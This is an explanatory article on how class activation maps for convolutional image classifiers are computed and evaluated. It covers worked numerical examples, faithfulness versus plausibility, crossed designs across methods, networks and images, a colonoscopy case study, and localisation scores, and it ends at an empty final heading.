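# Evaluating class activation maps: what the scores measure

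## How a class activation map is made

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image a convolutional network relied on when it scored the image for some class, such as "tiger cat". It is a kind of attribution map, or saliency map, which gives each pixel or region an importance for the network's output. The technique dates from 2015 and has dozens of variants. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), which introduces another, describes CAM methods as the dominant family of saliency methods.

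A convolutional network is an image classifier built from layers of small filters. Each filter slides across its input and gives a high number wherever the patch beneath it matches a pattern it learned in training. The grid of numbers from one filter is an activation map, so a layer with 512 filters produces 512 maps, one per channel. Early layers respond to edges and corners, and later ones to larger patterns such as parts of objects. The maps also get coarser in later layers. VGG-16, an older network that many papers in this area use for their tests, turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into activation maps of 14 by 14 cells at its last convolutional layer.

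The network then turns those grids into one score per class. Many networks first apply global average pooling, which replaces each activation map with its average. A final layer multiplies each average by a learned weight for the class and adds up the results. The total is the class's logit, a raw score with no fixed range. The softmax function then divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the class's confidence, a probability between 0 and 1. A class's confidence can therefore fall while its logit stays the same, if another class's logit rises.

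### From activation maps to a heatmap

Averaging discards position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that position is easy to recover because weighting and averaging can happen in either order. Weighting the activation maps first and then adding them cell by cell produces a grid whose average is the logit. This grid is the original CAM, and each cell holds that position's contribution to the logit.

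Later methods kept the recipe and mostly changed the weights. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on such methods, give a common form, which in the usual version reads:

`CAM_c(x) = ReLU( Σ_k w_k · A_k )`

Here `x` is the image, `c` the class, `A_k` the k-th activation map of the chosen layer and `w_k` its weight for that class. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Upsampling then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the nearest cells. Finally, rescaling stretches the values to the range from 0 to 1.

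A network small enough to work by hand has two activation maps of two by two cells, with weights 2 and −1 for the class:

```
A_1 = [ 4  1 ]    A_2 = [ 0  2 ]    2·A_1 − A_2 = [  8  0 ]
      [ 0  2 ]          [ 4  0 ]                  [ −4  4 ]
```

The average of the weighted sum is (8 + 0 − 4 + 4) / 4 = 2, which is the logit. Pooling first gives the same answer: the averages are 1.75 and 1.5, and 2 × 1.75 − 1.5 = 2. ReLU turns the −4 into 0. Enlarging the grid to four by four pixels and dividing by the maximum, 8, gives the final heatmap:

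```
1.00  0.75  0.25  0.00
0.75  0.59  0.28  0.13
0.25  0.28  0.34  0.38
0.00  0.13  0.38  0.50
```

Interpolation makes three of the four pixels in the top right quarter positive, although the network's sum is zero there. On VGG-16 each grid cell is stretched over 16 by 16 pixels, so the smooth outline of a hot region comes largely from the enlargement.

### Where the weights come from

The original CAM takes its weights from the network's final layer. This works only if global average pooling and a single weighted sum follow the last convolutional layer. For networks built differently, Zhou and colleagues replaced the later layers with pooling and retrained the networks, which in most cases lowered classification performance by 1 to 2%.

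Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method, meaning that it works on a trained network without changing it. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell of every activation map (how much the logit would change if that cell changed slightly) and averages it over each map to get that map's weight. In the small example, the weights are 0.5 and −0.25, a quarter of the original ones, and rescaling removes this factor. On a pooling network of this kind, CAM and Grad-CAM give the same heatmap.

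Grad-CAM++ keeps only the positive gradients and adds them up with a separate coefficient for each cell. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, derived the coefficients from higher-order derivatives so that the heatmap would show every object when an image has several of the same class. The coefficients seem to have very little effect. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed them for VGG-16 on 10,000 images and found that they clustered around one half, except for a few extreme outliers caused by a denominator close to zero. Dropping the negative gradients does change the heatmap. In the example, `A_2` gets a weight of zero, so the heatmap is just `A_1`.

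*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image, rescales it to between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by it, and runs the network on the result. The class's score on that masked image sets the activation map's weight. This procedure is very close to some of the tests later used to evaluate the finished class activation map. It is slow because every channel needs its own run. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) puts the running time for a ResNet-50 network on 50,000 images at more than 32 hours, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM.

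Most methods in the family give each activation map a single weight, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out. HiResCAM instead multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell, then adds up the channels. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) proved that when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the cells of the resulting grid are the terms that the network adds up to reach the logit, apart from a constant. HiResCAM matches CAM and Grad-CAM on pooling networks, but on other networks it can differ from Grad-CAM, even in where the map peaks.

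Eigen-CAM (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) is the only class-agnostic method of the six. It projects the activations onto their first principal component, the weighted mix of channels that best preserves their overall pattern. The calculation uses no class score, so the map is the same for "tiger cat" as for "boxer".

Muhammad and Yeasin present this as a strength. VGG-16 classified one of their photographs as "dogsled" with a confidence of 0.543 and gave "collie" 0.133, but the Eigen-CAM map still highlighted the collie. The map is useful for locating the animal, but it doesn't explain why the network preferred "dogsled". *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) states that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

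The same two activation maps give these values before upsampling, with each row divided by its maximum. Score-CAM is missing because its weights depend on further runs of the network.

| Method | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

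The bottom left cell counted against the class more than any other, and Eigen-CAM ranks it second.

### Choices made before any evaluation

Before researchers can score a class activation map, they must choose a class, a layer, whether to use the logit or the confidence, whether to apply ReLU, and how to upsample and rescale the map. Some protocols specify these choices. For example, *endoExplain* (2026), which audits classifiers of colonoscopy images, uses the logit of the positive class for its gradient methods, takes maps from the final convolutional block, resizes them to the image and rescales each one to between 0 and 1. When a paper omits these details, its scores are hard to compare with those of other papers.

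A class activation map depends on the class it is made for. In Zhou and colleagues' picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below. An evaluator must choose a class, usually the true label or the network's prediction. These differ only when the network is wrong. Cai argues for the prediction because using the true label mixes the network's accuracy into the map's score. In his example, a ResNet-18 network mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the map for "hammerhead" covered only the shark's tail, which gives at least a clue to the mistake.

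By default, a class activation map is made from the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps got steadily worse at shallower layers of the early networks VGG-16 and AlexNet. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) reports a similar result for brain scans, where maps from the lower layers were diffuse and did worse on all but one task. However, deeper layers have coarser grids, which is a reason to use a shallower one. Zhou and colleagues removed several convolutional layers from some of their networks to get a finer grid, and localisation improved.

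**Logit or confidence.** The Grad-CAM paper uses the logit, but Lerma and Lucas came across implementations that use the confidence, which is often easier to obtain from somebody else's model. The two can give different pictures. Cai worked out the relation for Grad-CAM before the ReLU. If `E_c` is the map from the logit of class `c` and `p_c` the confidence in that class, the map from the confidence is

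`p_c · Σ_{k≠c} p_k · (E_c − E_k)`

The confidence map is the class's own map minus the maps of its rivals, each weighted by the probability the network assigns to that rival. Regions that support the class and a rival equally cancel out. In a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, and the confidence map did not. But when the network is nearly certain, every rival's `p_k` is close to zero and the whole map fades. This happened with an axolotl that ResNet-18 recognised with a confidence above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The confidence map failed to highlight the animal, while the logit map succeeded. Score-CAM involves the same choice between logit and confidence, and its paper is inconsistent, since the pseudocode labels the score a logit while the text adopts the confidence.

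**ReLU.** Zhou and colleagues' formula has no ReLU. When Selvaraju and colleagues tried Grad-CAM without it, the error in locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. That is a good reason to use ReLU for finding objects, but a weaker one for using it to explain a score, because negative cells also contribute to the score. In the example, the −4 lowered the logit from 3 to 2. Cai calls ReLU a heuristic and suggests that the map before ReLU may be the proper explanation.

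**Upsampling.** Bilinear interpolation is common, but copying each cell into a block of identical pixels would be just as legitimate. In the example, copying would leave the top right quarter at zero. The map would look worse but show its true resolution more clearly.

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) lists two ways to rescale a map. One sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum. The other, min-max rescaling, subtracts the minimum and divides by the range. The two usually agree after ReLU, because the minimum is then usually zero, but not without it. Min-max rescaling of the example's raw sum gives 1.00, 0.33, 0.00 and 0.67, so a cell that contributed nothing gets 0.33. If the −4 were −40, the values would be 1.00, 0.83, 0.00 and 0.92, and nearly the whole picture would be highlighted. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*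 (2021) found this problem in real images whose maps had an exceptionally low minimum. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that the numbers are hard to put into plain words after either kind of rescaling.

### Rescaling hides how strong the evidence was

Suppose we give the same small network a second and a third image. For the second, every activation is a tenth of what it was for the first. The third is like the second, except that the bottom left cell of `A_2` stays at 4. Suppose also that the network has just one other class, whose logit is always 0.

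| Image | Weighted sum (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) | Logit | Confidence | Heatmap before upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 0, −4, 4 | 2.0 | 88% | 1, 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0, −0.4, 0.4 | 0.2 | 55% | 1, 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0, −4, 0.4 | −0.7 | 33% | 1, 0, 0, 0.5 |

The network's output supports the class fairly strongly for image 1, is close to neutral for image 2 and counts against the class for image 3. The heatmaps are still identical, because dividing by the maximum removed the difference in strength and ReLU removed the evidence against the class.

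Published figures show how far this can go. Wang and colleagues print a Score-CAM map for "bull mastiff", to which VGG-16 gave 49.6%, beside one for "tiger cat", to which it gave 0.2%, and both point clearly at the right animal. Selvaraju and colleagues went further and altered a picture of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 was more than 99.99% sure of an airliner. Its confidence in "boxer" was then about 10⁻²⁰, and the Grad-CAM map for the dog was still in the right place. Both papers count these cases in their method's favour. They also mean that a reader cannot tell from the colours whether the network believed in the class at all. (A tiny confidence only proves that the class's logit was far below the winner's, so the raw maps may not have been weak.)

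A partial remedy is to use one scale for a whole set of images, as *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) does with another kind of attribution map. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps concepts rather than classes, found that rescaling each image separately substantially raised the activation on images where the concept was absent. *CAPE* (2024) rebuilds the CAM so that its values are absolute contributions, comparable between classes. Per-image rescaling is still in use, and the easiest precaution is to print the logit and the confidence next to the heatmap.

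### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the network used to produce its output, and by its plausibility, which is how well it matches what a person thinks the evidence should be.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe a case where Grad-CAM maps were implausible but probably faithful. They trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The maps highlighted faces and hair, which are not proper evidence of a person's job. But the network was misclassifying female doctors and male nurses, and its accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90% after the researchers balanced the training pictures, which suggests that the maps showed what it was using. A map highlighting the white coat would have looked more plausible but hidden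 the problem.

The opposite error is easier to make, because a map that neatly covers the object looks right. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warned in 2017 that human ratings and overlap with a marked box may not match the factors behind the network's decision. Researchers have not fully heeded this warning. Cai finds that in many CAM methods, including Grad-CAM++, the ability to locate an object is confused with the ability to explain an output.

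A person can draw a reference for plausibility, but there is no reference for the faithfulness of a map of an ordinary photograph. An outline of the cat records where the cat is, while the network may have used only the ears, or the sofa. Looking inside the network only partly helps. In the small example, the raw grid accounts exactly for the last step, because its cells average to the logit, but it does not trace the result back past the activation maps. Each activation depends on a wide area of the image, through many layers that do not simply add things up, and there is no single right way to divide the result among the pixels. It is reasonable to ask either what happens if a pixel changes slightly or what happens if it disappears, and the answers can differ. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a fully faithful explanation would arguably be a description of the entire model, which nobody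 could read as a picture.

The Grad-CAM paper compares its maps with occlusion maps, which are made by covering patches of the image and recording how much the class's score changes. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older method that works on pixel gradients. The paper takes this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful. It is some evidence, but 0.254 is a low correlation, and the occlusion map changes with the size of the patch. The paper recommends 35 pixels because the result looks both sharp and smooth. When the two maps disagree, the correlation doesn't show which of them is wrong.

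## Whether a score describes the method, the network or the image

The score of a class activation map depends on everything that went into making and testing the map. It can be written as a function of six inputs:

`S(method, layer, network, image, class, test settings)`

"Network" here means one checkpoint, a single set of trained weights, so training the same architecture twice gives two networks. The test settings include the choice of test and details such as how many pixels to delete. Changing any of the six can change the score. Papers usually average S over many images, keep the rest fixed, and discuss the result as a property of the method.

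A single average score can't show whether the method, the network or the images are responsible for it. If the hottest pixel of a Grad-CAM map falls outside the object in 50% of a thousand images, Grad-CAM may produce poor maps, the network may have relied on the background, or the objects may be so small that almost any map would miss them. Even if the average is simply the sum of a baseline, a method effect, a network effect and an image effect, raising the method effect by ten points and lowering the network effect by ten still gives 50%. Testing more images makes the average more precise but doesn't separate these effects.

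The effects need not add up so simply, either. In this invented example, two methods explain two networks on the same images, and the numbers are the percentages of maps that miss the object:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Method B | 30% | 40% | 35% |

Suppose method B scores 30 points higher than method A on network 1 and 20 points lower on network 2. Its average lead of five points is far from the difference on either network. Statisticians call this dependence on the network an interaction, and real evaluations of class activation maps have large ones.

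### Three comparisons

To compare methods, an evaluator runs each one with the same network, images, class and test settings. Any difference in score then comes from the methods, though it may not hold for other networks or images. Comparing the scores image by image also removes much of the noise, since an image with a tiny object, for example, is hard for every method.

A method that scores higher on a test is only better at what that test measures. Draelos and Carin built two networks on which HiResCAM shows exactly the terms that the last layer adds up, while Grad-CAM does not. They compared both methods' maps with the outlines of objects in ordinary photographs. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the outlines slightly better, by 31.8% to 29.1% on one network and 29.4% to 28.9% on the other, so they scored higher on localisation even though only HiResCAM's maps were exact.

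Comparing scores across networks, with the method and images fixed, should show which network relies more on the object. Draelos and Carin argue that this works only if the method is guaranteed to match the network's computation. Low overlap between the map and the object then means the network used something else, such as the water around a boat. Without that guarantee, the scores may differ because the method suits one architecture better than another.

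In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (November 2026), the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in 25.5% of 165 scans for ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, a convolutional network. This was the best result of any pair of network and method. For DINOv2-L, a vision transformer, Grad-CAM did no better than chance on the same scans. Perhaps DINOv2-L made little use of the tumours, or perhaps Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks, represents a transformer badly. Three transformer-based models had 33 to 42% of their Grad-CAM energy (the sum of the map's values) in the outer tenth of the image, which is mostly border and background. This is suspicious, but it is consistent with both explanations.

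The choice of method can reverse a comparison between networks. *Position* (2026) uses the overlap between maps to measure how stable they are for medical image classifiers. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 looked much more stable than InceptionV3. With LayerCAM, which weights each cell by its own positive gradient, the ranking reversed. On normal cases, InceptionV3 scored 0.806 with LayerCAM and 0.622 with Grad-CAM++. The paper concludes that stability is a property of the model and method together, and its results support that.

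The remaining comparison keeps the method and network fixed and changes the images. It shows where a map does well or badly, for example on small objects or on images that are hard for the network. It is also needed to interpret a raw score. The brain tumours covered 1.6% of the image on average, so a randomly placed peak would land on one about 1.6% of the time. A hit rate of 25.5% is poor for finding tumours but about sixteen times chance.

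All three comparisons also assume one fixed test. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that metrics meant to measure the same quality disagreed strongly, so a method could rank high on one and low on another. This disagreement appeared across architectures and datasets.

### Crossing the comparisons

In a crossed design, every combination of method, network and image gets a score, so an evaluator can check whether method B beats method A on most networks or only on one. If the lead changes from network to network, an accurate report includes the full table of scores.

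Testing whether a ranking of methods holds across networks requires networks from separate training runs. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight attribution methods on six architectures and four datasets. Rankings often differed between settings but were remarkably consistent across checkpoints from the same run, so using ten checkpoints from one run would make a ranking look more general than it is.

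Retraining a network with a different random seed changes its initial weights and the order of the training images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that this can also change the maps. The paper's measures, which correlate the importance of image regions between models, stayed fairly stable across seeds. Some summary measures are evidently more robust than the individual maps, but an evaluator has to train several networks to find out which.

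A crossed design also lets researchers report how much of the variation in a score comes from each input. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) does this for scores of automatically written explanations of a language model's internal features. For one score on a small model, the text corpus and the random draw accounted for 88% of the variance, and the explainer for 5%. For another score on a larger model, paraphrasing was the largest source, at 57%. Readers could use a similar breakdown for class activation maps to judge whether a ranking of methods is informative.

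The same design should include control maps. A control map carries no explanation, so its score shows how high a map can score without one. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies diseases in photographs of leaves, has a simple example. Its insertion test restores pixels in order of importance and records the network's confidence, on a scale that ends at 1. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.932 and 0.925, but restoring the pixels in random order scored 0.902, so the maps themselves added at most 0.03.

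A control that ignores the network, such as a blob in the middle of the picture, can also be used to compare sets of images. The blob's score depends on the size and position of the objects, not on the network, so if it falls on a new set of images, those images are harder to hit.

### Five methods and nine networks on colonoscopy images

*endoExplain*, published in July 2026, comes close to a fully crossed design. It concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called polyps. Before any training, the researchers set aside 1,000 images of polyps with outlines. They then trained three architectures (EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-34 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) with three seeds each. For each of the nine networks and each of the 1,000 images, they made five class activation maps and two control maps, one random and one with a central blob, for a total of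 63,000 maps.

The researchers' main results come from one EfficientNet-B0, which they chose by its performance on validation images. After they adjusted its scores to be closer to real probabilities, it gave 172 of the 1,000 images a score of at least 0.90 for "polyp". The main measure is the percentage of maps whose peak lies outside the polyp. The researchers also replaced the top 20% of pixels with the mean colour and recorded how far the logit fell. As a control, they deleted the same number of pixels at random.

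| Map | Peak off the polyp, 172 images | Same images, range over nine networks | Peak off the polyp, all 1,000 | Fall in logit, 172 images | Fall in logit, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% | 10.5–93.0% | 76.4% | 0.798 | −0.359 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% | 13.4–98.3% | 79.6% | 0.672 | −0.370 |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% | 20.3–59.9% | 72.2% | 0.518 | −0.600 |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% | 2.3–65.7% | 40.2% | 1.657 | 0.321 |
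| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% | 4.1–25.0% | 45.4% | 1.687 | −0.192 |
| Central blob | 47.1% | unchanged | 51.9% | – | – |
| Random control | 82.6% | – | 83.2% | 1.906 | 0.562 |

In the first column of numbers, only the method varies, since the network and images are the same throughout. The peak was nearly always on the polyp with Eigen-CAM but usually off it with Grad-CAM++, so someone who used only one of these methods would report a result that depended on which they chose. The 11.6-point difference between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM is probably real, with a 95% interval from 5.2 to 18.6, but the 1.7-point difference between HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM could easily be chance.

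The blob missed 47.1% of the polyps, slightly fewer than Grad-CAM did. Grad-CAM therefore located polyps about as well as always choosing the middle of the image would have.

### Why Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should have agreed

The 45-point gap between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM is odd, because the two methods should give the same map on this kind of network. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.efficientnet* shows that the last convolution in an EfficientNet-B0 is followed by batch normalisation (a rescaling step) and a curved activation function called SiLU. The output then goes through average pooling, dropout (which is switched off outside training) and a single linear layer.

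Pooling gives every cell of an activation map the same gradient, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map, even though only Grad-CAM averages the gradients. XGrad-CAM uses an average weighted by the activations, so it should also produce that map, and all three methods should have missed exactly the same polyps.

The most likely explanation is that the maps came from an earlier point in the network. The paper identifies the layer only as the "final convolutional block". In PyTorch's code, that could mean the last of the network's repeated blocks, which comes just before the final convolution. The signal from that block still passes through SiLU, whose slope depends on its input, so the gradient differs from cell to cell.

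Averaging the gradients can move a map's peak. Suppose a map has two cells, with activations of 10 on the left and 4 on the right, and gradients of 0.1 and 1. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 1 and 4, so its peak is on the right. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, 0.55, which gives 5.5 and 2.2, so its peak is on the left.

The methods may also have used different layers. The researchers took HiResCAM from a separate library, pytorch-grad-cam. Its documentation, PyPI's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, tells users to choose the layer themselves and suggests layers for several common networks, but not for EfficientNet.

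If both maps came from the earlier block, HiResCAM's guarantee didn't hold either, and its 5.8% can't be treated as the true record of what the network used. The gap would also be specific to that layer and should disappear at the output just before pooling. A paper that reports "Grad-CAM" and "HiResCAM" without naming the exact layer omits a detail that could explain the whole difference.

### What changed with the network and the images

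The 95% interval around Grad-CAM's 50.6% runs from 43.0% to 58.1%. It covers only the uncertainty from sampling images, and may be too narrow even for that, since some frames may come from the same patient. Changing the network while keeping the same 172 images gave rates from 10.5% to 93.0%, a range more than five times as wide. A paper that tested one network on a large set of images would have reported a narrow interval without showing how much the rate varies between networks.

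The researchers kept the images fixed for this comparison. They also tested each network on only the images it scored at 0.90 or more, and Grad-CAM's rate then ranged from 6.6% to 97.4%. But the number of images ranged from 38 to 356, so that spread reflects differences between images as well as between networks. The fixed set has a smaller flaw, which is that its images were selected using one network, and the other eight may have been much less confident about them.

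When the evaluation went from the 172 images to all 1,000, HiResCAM's misses rose from 5.8% to 40.2% and Eigen-CAM's from 4.1% to 45.4%, so Eigen-CAM went from the lower miss rate to the higher. The controls help explain the rise. The blob's misses rose by only five points and the random map's by less than one, so the polyps in the larger set were not much smaller or further from the centre. Most of the rise must therefore come from how the network handled the images it scored lower.

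Polyp size did matter for the blob, which missed 18.5% of large polyps and 76.1% of small ones. HiResCAM missed 9.3% of the large and 6.5% of the small. Its lead over the blob was about 9 percentage points on large polyps and 70 on small ones, so an evaluator could get almost any lead in between by choosing the mix of sizes.

The same network and methods also did worse on images from other collections. The five methods' average overlap with the polyp ranged from 0.126 to 0.269 on the original 1,000 images, and from 0.088 to 0.162 on a collection called PolypGen. The blob's overlap also fell, from 0.253 to 0.146, so some of the decline is due to the images rather than the network's failure to generalise.

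### Deleting pixels at random

Without the random-deletion control, the results on the 172 images would misleadingly suggest that all five maps had found something the network used. Deleting the top pixels of any of the maps lowered the logit, but deleting random pixels lowered it more, by 1.906. Across all 1,000 images, HiResCAM was the only map whose top pixels lowered the logit when deleted, by 0.321, and random deletion again lowered it more, by 0.562.

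Random deletion probably does so much damage because it leaves small holes all over the picture and spoils every texture, while the top 20% of a class activation map tends to form a few compact patches. If so, compact patches in random places would be a fairer control. Even so, the result rules out the simple reading that any fall in the logit counts in a map's favour.

### Polyps and dye

The training data make the peaks even harder to interpret. Before removing a polyp, a doctor may inject coloured liquid under it to lift it from the bowel wall. Of the 721 positive training images, 702 showed polyps dyed this way and 19 showed ordinary ones. All 1,000 images used to test the maps showed ordinary polyps.

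There is good reason to suspect that the network had learned to detect dye. In a separate test, it recognised 98% of 149 dyed polyps but only two of six ordinary ones. All 18 of its false alarms were on images of dyed tissue left after a polyp's removal. Six ordinary polyps are too few for a reliable rate, but the false alarms also suggest that the network was responding to dye.

A map that peaks away from the polyp may therefore be wrong, or it may accurately show that the network relied on something else. The 172 images are the ones of ordinary polyps that this network scored highly despite its training. Something in them must have resembled the dyed examples, perhaps the shape of the polyp or a patch of colour elsewhere in the frame. If it was the patch of colour, a Grad-CAM map that peaked there was right. In that case, Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class, would have got its 4.1% by highlighting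 a conspicuous object that the network didn't use for its answer.

Dye can't explain why the methods disagreed, because they were all applied to the same network and images. But because of the dye, no one can use the polyp's outline to decide which method was right.

Using nine networks doesn't solve this problem either. A crossed design can separate the effects of only the inputs it varies, and all nine networks learned from the same images, so they could all have picked up the same shortcut. The missing comparison is with a second group of networks that have the same architectures but were trained mostly on ordinary polyps. If Grad-CAM's peaks then moved onto the polyps in the same 172 images, many of the original misses would have come from the networks. If Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still disagreed by 45 points at the same layer, that gap would come from the methods.

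## Comparing the map with the object's outline

Many image collections mark where each object is with an outline or a box. An evaluator can score a heatmap by how closely it matches this mark. Three such localisation scores are common.

The pointing game checks whether the map's highest value lies on the object. The score is the percentage of images where it does. *endoExplain* reported the percentage of images where the peak lay outside the polyp, which is 100% minus the pointing-game score.

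The energy share is the sum of the map's values on the object, divided by the sum over the whole image.

Computing the overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), requires a threshold on the map's values. The evaluator keeps every pixel at or above the threshold, then divides the number of pixels in both the kept region and the object by the number in either.

With `s_i` for the map's value at pixel `i`, `M` for the object's pixels and `τ` for the threshold, the scores for one image are:

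```
pointing game = 1 if the largest s_i lies in M, otherwise 0
energy share  = (sum of s_i over M) / (sum of s_i over the image)
IoU(τ)        = |{s_i ≥ τ} ∩ M| / |{s_i ≥ τ} ∪ M|
```

Suppose an object fills the four bracketed cells of a four by four grid, and two methods produce these maps:

```
Map A                      Map B
[1.0  0.6]  0.3  0.3       [0.8  0.4]  1.0  0.0
[0.6  0.6]  0.3  0.3       [0.4  0.4]  0.0  0.0
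 0.3  0.3   0.3  0.3        0.0  0.0   0.0  0.0
 0.3  0.3   0.3  0.3        0.0  0.0   0.0  0.0
```

Map A peaks on the object but also shows weak activation across the rest of the picture. Map B has no background activation, but its peak is one cell too far to the right.

| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss |
| Energy share | 2.8 / 6.4 = 44% | 2.0 / 3.0 = 67% |
| IoU at threshold 0.5 | 4 / 4 = 1.00 | 1 / 5 = 0.20 |
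| IoU at threshold 0.2 | 4 / 16 = 0.25 | 4 / 5 = 0.80 |

Map A scores better on two rows and map B on the other two, and which map has the higher IoU depends on the threshold. Min-max rescaling removes map A's haze, which raises its energy share to 100% and its IoU at threshold 0.2 to 1.00. Its IoU at threshold 0.5 falls to 0.25, because only the peak still reaches the threshold. Map B stays the same, so map A now scores better on every row.

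The object's size affects all three scores. This object fills a quarter of the grid, so a map with the same value everywhere gets an energy share of 25% and an IoU of 0.25. For an object that fills 60% of the picture, they would be 60% and 0.60. Scores from different collections are therefore hard to compare, and Eshghi and colleagues keep results from different protocols separate in their review.

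### Thresholds and simple baselines

Outlines take a lot of work to draw, so many collections have only boxes. The usual procedure is to threshold the map, draw the tightest box around the largest connected region, and count the image as correct if that box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the marked box.

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) examined how researchers had chosen the threshold. Weakly supervised localisation means finding objects with a network that learned only from class labels. The original CAM paper, which made this approach popular, kept everything above 20% of the map's maximum. A later method, CutMix, used 15%, another method searched over a grid of values, and some researchers had tuned their settings on the test images.

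Reported accuracy had meanwhile improved a lot, for example from 49.4% with CAM to 62.3% on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Choe and colleagues retrained CAM and the later methods, which mostly change how the network learns, and gave each one the same number of marked images for tuning. They scored boxes at each method's best threshold and outlines by average precision, which covers all thresholds. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the object, recall is the share of the object that the map highlights, and average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

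The comparison also included two baselines: a central blob and a network trained directly on the marked tuning images, of which there were 5 to 25 per class. The table gives averages over three architectures, with box accuracy for ImageNet and average precision for the other two collections.

| | ImageNet | CUB birds | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central blob | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |
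| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| CutMix, the best later method | 62.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| Network trained on the marks | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |

None of the later methods beat CAM on average. The blob got more than three quarters of CAM's score. In the conference version, *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), 66% of randomly chosen training settings produced maps for bird images that scored below the blob.

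Much of the earlier progress seems to have come from the scoring. The best threshold differed greatly between datasets and architectures, so any fixed value favoured some methods. The older accuracy figures also counted an image as correct only if the network got the class right. Two later methods, HaS and ACoL, improved classification by 2.8 and 2.3 points but worsened localisation by 1.4 and 3.7, and a combined score can hide the drop in localisation. The choice of rescaling also changed the ranking, as CutMix scored 0.5 points below CAM with min-max rescaling and 0.2 above it when the researchers divided by the maximum.

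### What a high or low score can mean

Even with a good protocol, a localisation score only measures how well the map matches the object. A map is faithful if it shows what the network used, so whether a high score indicates faithfulness depends on whether the network used the object.

| | The map shows what the network relied on | The map shows something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The network relied on the object** | High score | Low score |
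| **The network relied on the background** | Low score | High score, if the map falls on the object |

Both faithful and wrong maps can score high or low. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a map that correctly highlights the water scores low, and one that wrongly highlights the boat scores high.

The table slightly oversimplifies, because an unfaithful map can fall anywhere, including on the object by luck. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, list three ways to get a low score: a sound network with a bad saliency method, a bad network with a sound method, or a bad network with a bad method. They worry most that someone will reject a sound network because of a bad map.

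Averaging over many images doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a network relies on the object in 70 of 100 images and on the background in the other 30. A perfectly faithful method would score 70% in the pointing game, while a method that always highlights the most conspicuous object, regardless of what the network relies on, could score 100%.

The score is evidence of faithfulness only if a separate experiment has shown that the network relies on the object. For example, researchers could move the objects onto new backgrounds. If the network's outputs barely changed, a low score would count against the map. High accuracy on ordinary test images does not show that the network relies on the object, because those images often contain the same shortcuts as the training images.

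### Why a perfect map can miss most of the object

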